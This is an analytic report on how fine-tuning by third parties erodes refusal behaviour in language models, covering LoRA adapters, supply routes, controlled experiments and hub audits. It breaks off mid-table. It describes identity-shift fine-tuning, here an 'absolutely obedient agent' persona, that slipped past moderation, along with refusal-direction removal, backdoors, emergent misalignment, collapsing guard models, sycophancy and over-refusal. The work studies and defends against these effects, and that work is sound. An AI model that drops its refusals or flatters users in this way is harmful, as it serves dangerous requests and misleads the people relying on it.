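# Safety and vendor-assurance risks of third-party fine-tuned AI models in companies

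## How companies come to run models that others have fine-tuned

A third-party fine-tuned model is a language model built by one organisation, trained further by another party, and run by a company that did neither. The fine-tuner may be a software supplier, a cloud provider, a university group or one person with a rented graphics card. The extra training can make a model better at summarising contracts or answering in Polish. It can also change the model's safety behaviour, meaning how it responds to harmful, adversarial or sensitive requests, including when it refuses. Companies normally check suppliers through vendor assurance, which consists of questionnaires, certificates, contracts and reviews. Most of this work covers security controls and documents, and a company may learn little from it about how a model answers.

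### Parent models and fine-tuning

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set the weights in stages. Pre-training on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may follow a question with more questions. Instruction training then uses examples of requests with good answers to teach the model to answer. Safety training, often with the same methods, teaches it to refuse some requests and help with the rest. The result is an "instruct" model, the type used in most chatbots.

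Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to suit a task, domain or style. A supplier to insurers might take an instruct model and train it on 20,000 old claims letters. The model it started from is the parent model. (Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, uses "base model" for any parent, whether or not that parent has had safety training, which is a regular source of confusion.)

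Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, count safety training as a form of fine-tuning. Safety training adjusts a model's ordinary weights, and the standard procedure doesn't stop later training from changing those same weights, so later training can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. Li and colleagues use the term "safety alignment drift", or safety drift for short, when a model departs from its original safety policy without needing any special input to set it off. The model may answer harmful requests that its parent refused, or refuse harmless ones. A model with safety drift can also have a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

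### Adapters and the LoRA arithmetic

Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a file as large as the parent model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a method that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the parent's weights and trains a small set of additions to them. The file that holds these additions is called an adapter.

Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers that multiply the signal as it passes through. For each matrix W that the trainer chooses to adapt, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A. The model then runs with a modified matrix W', which Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from an AI company, writes as

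W' = W + (α/r)BA

W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W and can be added to it entry by entry. The trainer picks a small rank r, and the constant α scales the addition. B starts as all zeros, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like its parent.

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models with seven or eight billion weights, it has 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072, or 0.8% as many as W. The proportion is similar across a whole model. A rank-16 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta, would have about 44 million numbers, or roughly 0.5% as many as the model, based on parameter counts from Thinking Machines.

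An adapter can alter a model's behaviour on any input, so the 0.8% figure is not a measure of how much the behaviour can change. The product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 grid, normally with no zeros, so adding it shifts all 16.8 million entries of W. The low rank limits the variety of the change, because A reduces the incoming signal to 16 numbers and B spreads them over the 4,096 numbers of the output. It does not limit the size of the change, which depends on α and on the values in A and B. Every word of every prompt goes through the adapted matrices, whatever the subject. A request for help with a poison goes through the same matrices as a request for a claims letter, even if the training data contained only claims letters.

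Even a small adapter file can train a model effectively. Thinking Machines found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, and that rank 1 was enough for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the model improves by having its answers scored. LoRA did worse when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity and, in some settings, when training used large batches, meaning many examples for each update of the weights. It also did worse when the adapter covered only the attention matrices, one of the groups of matrices in each layer. The experiments measured prediction error and mathematics scores, but not the effect on refusals.

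Adapters spread because they save storage. With OpenAI's GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions, including the base model they share, take about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. An operator can keep the adapter separate and swap it for another in moments, or can add the adapter's update, BA, to the original weights, W, and store the sum. The merged model has no separate adapter file and looks like any other full-size model.

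### The supply

A model hub is a public site where anyone can publish and download models. In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia said that Hugging Face, one such hub, had more than 3 million models and was used by more than 200,000 companies, and agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. The companies expect to close the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report cited in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

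Many of the models on the Hugging Face hub are modified versions of other developers' models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* cites a Hugging Face count of more than 151,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) attributes 21% of downloads to models made by supervised fine-tuning of another model. Developers with no affiliation often do this work, and Hugging Face (2026) reported that they accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022.

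Use is very uneven, though. According to the same report, the 200 most popular models account for about half of all downloads, and roughly half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads each. So 3 million is a poor guide to how many models companies run. A company that picks an obscure fine-tune because it suits the task also cannot count on thousands of earlier users having found its faults.

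A fine-tuned model can be several steps removed from its original developer. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one example, IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 descendants in a tree that spans five generations. Eighteen derive directly from IBM's model: five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations, which are copies with the weights rounded to take up less memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own, so the other 128 models all descend from those two. A buyer who sees "Granite" in the name of one of those 128 may be getting the work of three or four successive parties.

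### Five routes into a company

How much a company knows about the person who changed the model depends largely on how the model arrived.

| Route | Who made the change | Who hosts the model | Contract with the maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct download from a hub | Whoever published it, from a large firm to an anonymous account | The company, on its own or rented machines | No; at most a public licence |
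| Adapter added to a parent model already in use | The adapter's publisher, often unconnected with the parent's developer | Whoever already hosts the parent | Usually none, even where one covers the parent |
| Entry in a cloud model catalogue | The cloud provider, the parent's developer or a third firm | The cloud provider | Always one with the cloud provider; with the maker, it depends on the listing |
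| Weights imported into a managed service | Whoever made the weights that the company uploads | The cloud provider | Only if the company commissioned the work |
| Supplier's product with a fine-tuned model inside | The supplier, or someone further up the chain | The supplier, or the supplier's cloud provider | Yes if the supplier did the fine-tuning; otherwise usually none |

Vendor assurance is most likely to miss models that are downloaded directly, because no money changes hands and there may be no purchase order or anything else to start a supplier review. The licence gives permission to use the files but no assurance about how they behave, and the common open-source licences disclaim warranties. The permission itself can also be unreliable. Laufer and colleagues found that derivative models tend to have more permissive licences than their parent models, sometimes contrary to the parent's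 own terms.

Adapters raise a different problem, because the company has already approved the parent model. According to IBM's *Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine tuning*, a watsonx.ai customer deploys an adapter in the same space as its parent and can use one parent with several adapters. Thinking Machines notes that a single server can keep many adapters in memory and use them at the same time. The claims and complaints departments may therefore be running models that behave differently, while the company's records show one approved model.

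A cloud model catalogue is a cloud provider's list of models that customers can deploy on its service, including models made by others. Constellation Research observes that companies can increasingly buy open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) as managed services, without running the infrastructure themselves. Whether the provider vouches for a model depends on the platform's terms, but customers can easily assume that it does because its name is on the invoice and the security certificates. There is even less basis for this assumption when a company imports the weights, because the company chose and uploaded the file and the provider only runs it, perhaps through the same interface as the models in its own catalogue.

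The last route is the hardest for a buyer to inspect. A company that buys a claims-handling tool or a customer-service bot has a contract, a named account manager and a completed questionnaire, but these all concern the supplier. If the supplier took its model from a hub, the problem with direct downloads remains, but the buyer cannot see it.

*Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, voluntary guidance from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, comes closest to an agreed description of these roles. It distinguishes between model providers, who train the original model, model adapters, who fine-tune it (its examples include Meditron, a version of Meta's Llama for medicine), hosting services, and application developers. It gives model providers the primary role in safety and misuse evaluations, and adapters and application developers a secondary role. This is sensible for evaluating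 the original model, but it places the main evaluation before fine-tuning. Partnership on AI also wants adapters and application developers to keep evaluating the adapted model, but a company that downloads a model from a hub has no easy way to make the adapter do so.

### What a download contains

A model on a hub is a folder of files, and several of them besides the weights can affect what comes out.

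Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which come in more than one file format. The format matters for security because files in Python's older pickle format can run code when a program opens them. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends the safetensors format instead. Quantized copies, in which the weights have been rounded, often come from someone other than the fine-tuner, and the rounding alters the model further.

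The configuration records the model's architecture and settings such as the marker for the end of a text. FriendliAI (2025), which sells model hosting, warns that leaving this marker undefined can produce endless or malformed output. The tokenizer files, which split text into the units the model works with, also affect every input.

The chat template is a small script that formats every prompt before it reaches the model. It marks where the user's turn begins and ends, and can insert standing instructions that neither the user nor the company wrote. Someone who edits the template can change a model's answers without changing its weights. Some models also come with program code that runs on the company's machines and can alter inputs and outputs or do something unrelated.

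A model card is the description published with a model, stating its origin, training, uses and limits. The card does not directly affect the model's output, although a developer who copies its sample code also copies the settings in that code. It is often the only document available to a reviewer. In *Model Cards*, Hugging Face asks publishers to cover intended uses, limitations, training data and evaluation results, but it does not require a card. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of the models they studied, with a median length of 238 words, and cards tend to get shorter and more formulaic from parent to derivative. The publisher also normally types the parent model's name into the card. Neither the release checklist nor the guidance on cards includes an item on whether the new model still refuses what its parent refused.

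A reviewer who wants to know whether a third-party fine-tuned model is safe to deploy can get information about its parent model and its publisher much more easily than a test of the model itself. The parent's developer may have published extensive safety results, and the publisher may be a well-known firm with certificates in order. There are good reasons to consider this information, since the parent's developer has probably spent far more on safety testing than any buyer could, and a reputable publisher has every reason to avoid shipping something harmful. But the safety results describe the parent model, W, rather than the fine-tuned model the company is running, W', and even an honest publisher may never have checked the difference. Whether a review of the parent or the publisher can replace a test of the fine-tuned model depends on how far fine-tuned models depart from their parents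 in practice, and on whether anyone can predict that departure from the documents.

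## Controlled experiments on fine-tuning and safety behaviour

The most direct way to measure how fine-tuning affects a model's refusals is to train a copy of the parent model on a chosen dataset, put the same harmful requests to both models and compare their answers. The usual measure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, though some groups report the refusal rate instead. Because the two models differ only in the extra training, any gap too large to be chance must come from that training.

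### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a paid service without releasing the weights, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. Both models are now well out of date. The test had 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the researchers measured the share that scored 5, which is stricter than counting every answer that complied.

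Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, undid most of its safety training. The share of its answers with the top harm score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, and the fine-tuning cost less than $0.20. For Llama-2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with a hundred.

The researchers then wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but gave the model a new identity as an "absolutely obedient agent" and taught it to begin each answer by agreeing. When users addressed the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo by its new name, its harmfulness rate was 87.3%, compared with 0% for the original model under the same prompt. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of the ten examples, so a check of the training data for harmful content would have passed them.

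Most suppliers have no such intentions, so results on ordinary data are more relevant to them. Qi and colleagues trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. One pass through Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, respectively. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally increased the damage, so two suppliers could start from the same parent model and the same data and end up with different models. The damage also varied by subject, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker areas.

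### Sixteen fine-tunes under one recipe

In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison on newer models. Their software, SafeTune, measures safety drift and applies repairs. They trained four instruct models on up to five kinds of ordinary data, using the same adapter settings and one pass through the data each time. They then averaged each model's refusal rates across seven public tests. Of the 16 fine-tuned models, 15 refused less often than their parent models and one showed no change. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

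| Parent model | Parent's refusal rate | Mathematics | Code | General instructions (Dolly) | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

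After training on code, Llama-3.2-3B refused 13.6% of harmful requests, down from 78.1%, while Qwen3-4B's refusal rate hardly changed. A reviewer who knew only that a supplier had fine-tuned a model "on code" could not tell whether its refusal rate had fallen sharply or stayed about the same. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smallest changes may be noise, but run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain a fall of 64.5 points.

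The averages also hide differences between tests. The medical version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of requests on HarmBench but 22.1% on AdvBench. The scoring may explain part of this gap. A trained model judged the HarmBench answers, whereas the AdvBench score depends on whether an answer opens with a stock refusal phrase, so a model that refused in different words would appear to comply.

Fine-tuning on mathematics looks almost harmless in the table, but another laboratory found a large effect on one of two small models. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, trained both models on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. An AI judge then scored their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with higher scores being worse. With an adapter, Qwen3-1.7B went from 1.24 to 3.63, the worst result of any benign dataset tested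 on that model. Llama-3.2-3B barely changed, scoring 1.11 before training and 1.10 after.

Some groups found much smaller effects. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the same parent model Seth and colleagues used, on legal, cybersecurity, engineering and general data, with the same adapter rank and scaling. They then attacked each model with software that searches for wording that gets past refusals. The attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time on the parent and between 20.0% and 21.7% on the four fine-tunes. Even the larger of these differences are slight. The percentages are consistent with a test of 80 prompts per attack, in which a rise of five points would be four prompts. The attack success rate was 2.9 points higher for the legal model than for the parent, while the refusal rate of Seth and colleagues' legal model fell by 28.4 points. The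 two groups used different legal texts and different tests, and Pandey and colleagues stopped training once the prediction error reached a set level. Any of these could explain the difference in results, and neither study separates their effects.

*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) describes a public instruction dataset that maintained or improved the safety of models fine-tuned on it, and links the effect partly to the structure of the answers. Most other datasets in the study weakened safety, by amounts that varied between models.

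Two of Seth and colleagues' cases are closer to what a company might buy. In one, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical examination test barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusals on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. The other case was a credit-risk assistant trained on 1,035 loan decisions. General refusals dropped only from 91.5% to 87.5%, while the share of answers that justified a decision by a protected attribute such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Refusals of improper lending requests fell from 8.3% to 0%, but the parent model had hardly refused any to begin with, and the figures fit a test of 24 prompts in which two refusals became none. The rise in biased answers is more informative, and a general safety test would have missed it.

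### Customer messages and other languages

Companies often fine-tune on their own records, which contain names, telephone numbers and booking references. Choudhari and Singh, in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, tested whether this personal information affects safety as well as privacy. They trained open chat models of up to eight billion weights on 5,000 real pairs of customer-support messages from a booking service, once with the personal information removed and once with it left in. In a third version, they kept the information but swapped the speakers' roles.

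Although all of this data was harmless in the usual sense, training on it cut the average rate of firm refusals on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, from 42.6% in the parent models to single digits. The effect was worst when the data contained personal information, and those models also leaked personal details in more than a tenth of their answers to harmful requests. Some leaked identifiers when asked philosophical questions. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks but did not reliably restore refusals. Choudhari and Singh recommend removing personal information as a safety measure in its own right. That seems sensible, though a supplier who does so should still expect some drift in safety behaviour, because the booking messages themselves weakened refusals.

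The language of the training data also matters. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless English prompts and answers into eight other languages, from Spanish and Chinese to Irish and Tagalog. They trained six models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on each version, repeated every run three times, and tested the results with SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful prompts in English and in the training language. Including variations in the settings, they produced 357 models.

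The largest rise they highlight was in Gemma-3-4B. After training on the Portuguese data, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as its parent model, though it started from a low rate because parent models usually complied less often in other languages than in English. In English, Gemma-3-4B generally became less compliant after training in another language. A company that bought the Portuguese version and tested it only in English would probably have concluded that fine-tuning had made it safer.

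Other models behaved differently. Gemma-3-1B's compliance with harmful requests often doubled, in both English and the training language, with Irish the one exception. Qwen3-0.6B mostly complied less after training, but it also became less willing to help with harmless requests, so the extra refusals may reflect general damage. On a test made up only of harmful prompts, this over-refusal would look like an improvement. Changes in general knowledge scores did not reliably predict these shifts in behaviour. Hawkins and colleagues deliberately used strong adapter settings, with a scaling factor four times that of Seth and colleagues, but they still found drift when they repeated some runs at the lower factor.

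### Guard models

Many companies place a guard model in front of the main one to classify each request as safe or harmful. Fine-tuning can weaken the guard model too, so it may not compensate for a main model that has stopped refusing. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful prompts before the training and none afterwards. The refusal rate of WildGuard, an open-source guard, fell from 35% to 5%.

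Granite Guardian's outputs all became ambiguous, with neither a refusal nor harmful content, rather than approving harmful requests. In a real system, the effect depends on how the surrounding software handles an unclear answer from the guard. If it blocks the request, the product stops working and someone notices. If it lets the request through, the protection is lost, perhaps without anyone noticing.

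The experiment has two weaknesses. The behavioural test used only 20 harmful prompts and scored the responses by keywords, so WildGuard's drop was only from seven refusals to one. Alpaca is also a strange choice for a guard model. Hossain and colleagues want to know what happens when a company adapts its guard to a field such as medicine or law, but a company doing that would presumably use labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable requests. Fine-tuning on Alpaca instead trains the guard to write recipes and summaries, so it's not surprising that it stops classifying requests. The result is good evidence that a fine-tuned guard needs testing, but weaker evidence that sensible adaptation would ruin one.

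### Narrow training with broad effects

A fine-tuned model can also misbehave when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads it to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the best-known case, recounted in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. A test that counts refusals of harmful requests may not detect this problem, because the model can give harmful answers to innocent questions.

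Springer and colleagues tested a related effect by training their two small models on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice, then giving them the 520 harmful requests. With an adapter trained on the financial advice, Llama-3.2-3B's average harm score rose from 1.11 to 4.71, close to the 4.89 it reached after training on openly harmful examples. The medical advice raised it to 2.46. For Qwen3-1.7B, each dataset raised the score from 1.24 to about 3.9. So a file of poor investment tips, which someone inspecting it quickly might classify as ordinary finance data, weakened one model's refusals nearly as much as explicit instructions for causing harm. These results show that narrow training can weaken refusals in general, but they do not measure harmful answers to harmless questions.

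The broader effect probably appears only when the training data is bad in some way. Pandey and colleagues tested their models for traits including toxicity, dishonesty and gender bias, and found little change in the models trained on ordinary legal, cybersecurity and engineering data.

A friendly tone might be an exception. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training a model for general warmth leads it to comply affectionately with harmful requests. It also cites earlier work in which training on warm answers increased sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, by eleven percentage points. Suppliers of customer-service and companionship products have reason to train for warmth.

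### How refusals weaken

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. One can picture the list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. Harmful and harmless prompts tend to land in different regions, and the line from the middle of one region to the middle of the other gives a direction associated with refusal. If r is an arrow of length one along that line and h is the model's current point, this formula removes the refusal direction and leaves everything else in place:

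h' = h − (r · h)r

Seth and colleagues demonstrate this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model whose internal activations have 896 dimensions. The model refused all four harmful test prompts at first, and none after they removed a single direction. They also cite earlier work by Arditi and colleagues in which safety declines as this direction weakens.

Safety behaviour is similarly concentrated in a small share of the weights. In an experiment that Springer and colleagues cite, removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% had little effect. If refusal depends on so few parts of the model, training for another purpose can damage refusal while leaving most of the model's other abilities intact.

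A model can refuse less often and still recognise harm. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained aligned models on 100 benign examples, after which attacks succeeded up to 85.7% of the time. They then read each intermediate layer as if it were the last, to see which words were most likely at that point. Before the benign training, refusal words overtook compliant ones in the late layers. Afterwards, the refusal signal still rose, but the compliance signal rose earlier and went higher. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase could halve the attack success rate without changing the weights, which would be hard to explain if the model no longer recognised the requests as harmful. *DataShield* (2026) also concludes that benign fine-tuning leaves the perception of harm intact and makes the model more compliant overall.

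This would explain why fine-tuning on Dolly and Alpaca damages safety behaviour so much, since nearly every example in them shows a model doing what the user asked. It cannot be the whole explanation, because mathematics datasets contain no refusals either, and training on them did almost no damage to Seth and colleagues' models.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, looked instead at the data used to train the model to refuse. They hypothesised that refusals learned from a narrow set of examples break easily when later training data resembles those examples. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers built their own chat model from Llama-2-7B. They represented each training example as a point, as above, and measured similarity by the angle between points. For each later task, they selected three sets of safety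 examples (the most similar to the task, the least similar, and a random selection) and trained a separate model with each set.

After training on 5,000 safety examples and then fine-tuning on Alpaca, the high-similarity model gave harmful answers 44.67% of the time and the low-similarity model 39.67%. The largest gap that Hsiung and colleagues report, 10.33 points, matches runs in which they also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The amount of safety data seems to matter more than its similarity. Using the full set of about 7,700 examples, similar and dissimilar together, lowered the Alpaca figure to 32.33%. With 1,000 examples, the random selection did worse than both the high- and low-similarity selections, which does not fit the hypothesis.

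*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) appears to contradict this, with a proof that overlap between safety data and task data improves the trade-off between safety and ability. But the proof applies to training on both kinds of data at once, whereas Hsiung and colleagues mainly compared safety data used first with task data used later. Task examples that resemble the safety data could well reinforce refusals when the two are trained on together, but overwrite them when the task data comes later.

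### Why a safe starting direction is not enough

There is a good argument that ordinary fine-tuning should be harmless. A model has billions of weights, but only a small set of directions in the space of possible weight changes affects refusal. An update for an unrelated task should therefore be nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to those directions. For a random update in n dimensions, the share of its squared length that falls within d chosen dimensions is about d/n. With eight billion weights and 1,000 directions that affect refusal, that share is about one part in eight million.

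Springer and colleagues accept this for a random update and argue that training does not stay random or straight. Training follows the slope of the error, and the slope changes as the weights move. A simplified example with two weights shows what can happen. Let x be a weight that matters for the task and y one that matters for safety, both starting at zero, and suppose that near the start the training error is

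L = ½(x − 1)² − cxy

where c is a small positive number that links the two weights. The slope in the y direction is −cx. This is zero at the start, so the first step changes only x. Once x has moved, the slope in y is no longer zero, and the following steps move y as well. After a short training time t, x is roughly t and y is roughly ct²/2. The harm to safety grows with the square of y, and therefore with t⁴. Doubling the training time at this early stage multiplies the harm by about 16.

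Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this for real models under three conditions. Safety must depend on a few highly sensitive directions, the first updates must nearly avoid them, and the curvature of the training error must push later updates towards them. The third condition plays the role of c. A defence that checks only the initial direction of training would then miss the problem, and a model might seem stable for a while before its refusals quickly break down.

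The proof is useful, but it does not fully support their claim that degradation is unavoidable. It shows only that drift follows if the curvature pushes towards the sensitive directions. Their experiments confirm that the sensitivity is concentrated, but they did not measure the push, because the calculation requires too much computation for models of this size, and they did not test the t⁴ growth. Two of their results are exceptions to the claim. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.10 both after adapter training on mathematics and after adapter training on dialogue summaries, no worse than its parent's 1.11.

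### Whether anyone can predict the drift

These explanations overlap, and more than one could be true. Springer et al. and Guo et al. both find that refusal depends on a few sensitive directions. Seth et al. cite contrary work by Ponkshe et al., who found that no simple division of the weights separates safety from ability. If Ponkshe et al. are right, a supplier cannot preserve refusals just by protecting one part of the model.

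Studies disagree more sharply about which training examples weaken safety. Earlier research, which Springer and colleagues build on, attributes the harm to a minority of examples that push the weights in the same direction as harmful data would. When Springer and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, 100 Alpaca examples chosen this way raised the harm score to 3.70, against 1.76 for 100 random ones. Guo and colleagues found that selected and random examples weakened safety to a similar degree. Their model was safety-trained on a dataset called Align-10k, and one possible reason for the difference is that this training was limited enough for almost any data to undo it.

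The disagreement matters in practice because several groups hope to predict drift from the training data alone. *DataShield* scores examples before training by how far they push a model towards compliance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites a finding that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats do the most harm, which is hard to reconcile with the mild effect of mathematics in Seth and colleagues' table. Pandey and colleagues found that longer and more toxic answers in the training data correlated with more successful attacks, but they had only six datasets, two of them openly harmful. Even a reliable method would mostly help the party doing the fine-tuning. A company that downloads the model often has no access to the training data and almost never has access to the parent model's safety data.

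Springer and colleagues offer a measure that a buyer could in principle calculate, since it needs the weights of the parent and the fine-tuned model and a set of safe example answers. Their Overlap Score combines the change in the weights, Δ, with a matrix F that records how sensitive the model's safe answers are to each possible change:

Overlap Score = ΔᵀFΔ

A large score means fine-tuning moved the weights in directions that matter for safety. For full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones, but it missed the 100 selected Alpaca examples, which were among the most damaging to Llama-3.2-3B. For adapters, the score showed no clear relationship with harm.

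Other internal measurements also fail to predict behaviour reliably. In the guard model WildGuard, the internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts grew slightly while refusals fell from 35% to 5%, although Hossain and colleagues argue that this separation predicts a guard model's behaviour. Hawkins and colleagues found that small internal shifts went with more compliance in Llama models and less in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models, so the size of a shift does not show whether a model has become more or less compliant. No published method yet replaces testing the finished model, and Seth and colleagues likewise advise measuring each deployed model instead of inferring its drift from the subject it was trained on.

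### From cause to frequency

The experiments leave little doubt that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse far fewer harmful requests. Several independent groups have produced the effect in different model families, and comparing the fine-tuned models with their parent models rules out that they were already unsafe.

These experiments do not estimate how often safety behaviour drifts in the models that companies download. Seth and colleagues' figure of 15 out of 16 counts combinations that the researchers chose and trained with one recipe, not a random sample from a model hub. Most of the parent models in these studies had eight billion weights or fewer, and the same few public datasets recur. A commercial fine-tuner might mix refusals into the training data, test the result and discard bad versions, which would make drift rarer than in the laboratory. A hobbyist might make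 it more common by training for longer, with larger steps, on data that nobody has read. Only tests of models that other people have already published can show how often drift occurs in practice.

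## Safety audits of fine-tuned models published on hubs

Researchers who test models that other people have published do not control the training. They often do not know the data or the settings, and sometimes they have to guess which parent model a model came from. The advantage is that they are testing files that a company could download.

Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, examined 100 models, some of them widely used medical and legal fine-tunes and others controlled adaptations of open models. The fine-tuning was benign, and the tests covered general safety and dangers specific to the field. Safety behaviour changed a great deal, by amounts that varied between models. The tests often contradicted each other, with models frequently improving on some while getting worse on others.

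Disagreement between safety tests is a bigger problem for a buyer than the size of the changes. If two reputable tests disagree about whether a fine-tuned model is safer than its parent, there is no single answer, and a supplier who runs several tests can truthfully publish only the result that improved. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* concludes that evaluating the parent is not enough to manage the risk, and that the fine-tuned model needs to be tested again in conditions close to its intended use.

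In medicine, general and specialised safety tests can give different results. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tests general models, medical models and systems with guardrails on a new set of 1,100 high-risk medical queries. Models that looked safe under standard assumptions still gave unsafe answers that a person could act on. Medical fine-tuning did not reliably improve safety, and it may have made the harmful answers more usable. This is plausible because a model trained on more information about drug doses can give more useful answers to someone who wants to misuse them. A harmful-compliance rate would not capture this difference, because vague and precise answers both count as compliance.

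### A census of small models

Han and Takahashi (2026), of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, report results for each model separately in *Safety Direction Adapter*, so readers can see the individual results as well as the averages. Their main aim was to build a patch that restores lost refusals, and the audit provided measurements from before the patch was applied.

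Han and Takahashi started from a snapshot of Hugging Face taken on 7 January 2026 and ranked parent models with one to two billion weights by the number of models derived from them. For four of the leading parents, they collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters. A keyword search of the model cards cut these to 1,298, and a language model then checked each card for the task, the training method, the dataset and anything about safety. They picked a varied shortlist by hand from the better-documented models and kept two families for testing, one built around Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and the other around Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B.

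Only 147 of the 1,298 model cards searched (11%) had anything about safety, and only 65 covered all four points. Even 11% is an overestimate, because Han and Takahashi's tables count a statement that the publisher has removed the model's refusals as a safety note.

The final 14 models consist of the two official instruct models, which serve as the reference points, and 12 others. Han and Takahashi ran them on 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total and grouped the results into four axes:

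- Safety covers harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past refusals) and prompt injection, in which text given to the model contains hostile instructions.
- Cyber covers requests for help with computer attacks.
- Excess covers over-refusal, using harmless requests that look suspicious.
- General covers knowledge and reasoning.

Every axis runs from 0 to 100, and higher is always better. For a safety or cyber benchmark, the score is

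S = 100 × (1 − share of unsafe answers)

and each benchmark on an axis has equal weight, however many prompts it contains. Han and Takahashi used about 60% of the prompts to build their patch, so the scores come from the other 40%, or roughly 5,000 prompts.

The table shows how much each model's score differed from that of the official instruct model. A minus sign means a worse score, and in the last column it means the model refused more harmless requests.

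| Model | Purpose | Safety | Cyber | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Meta's model before instruction training | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, using content-safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
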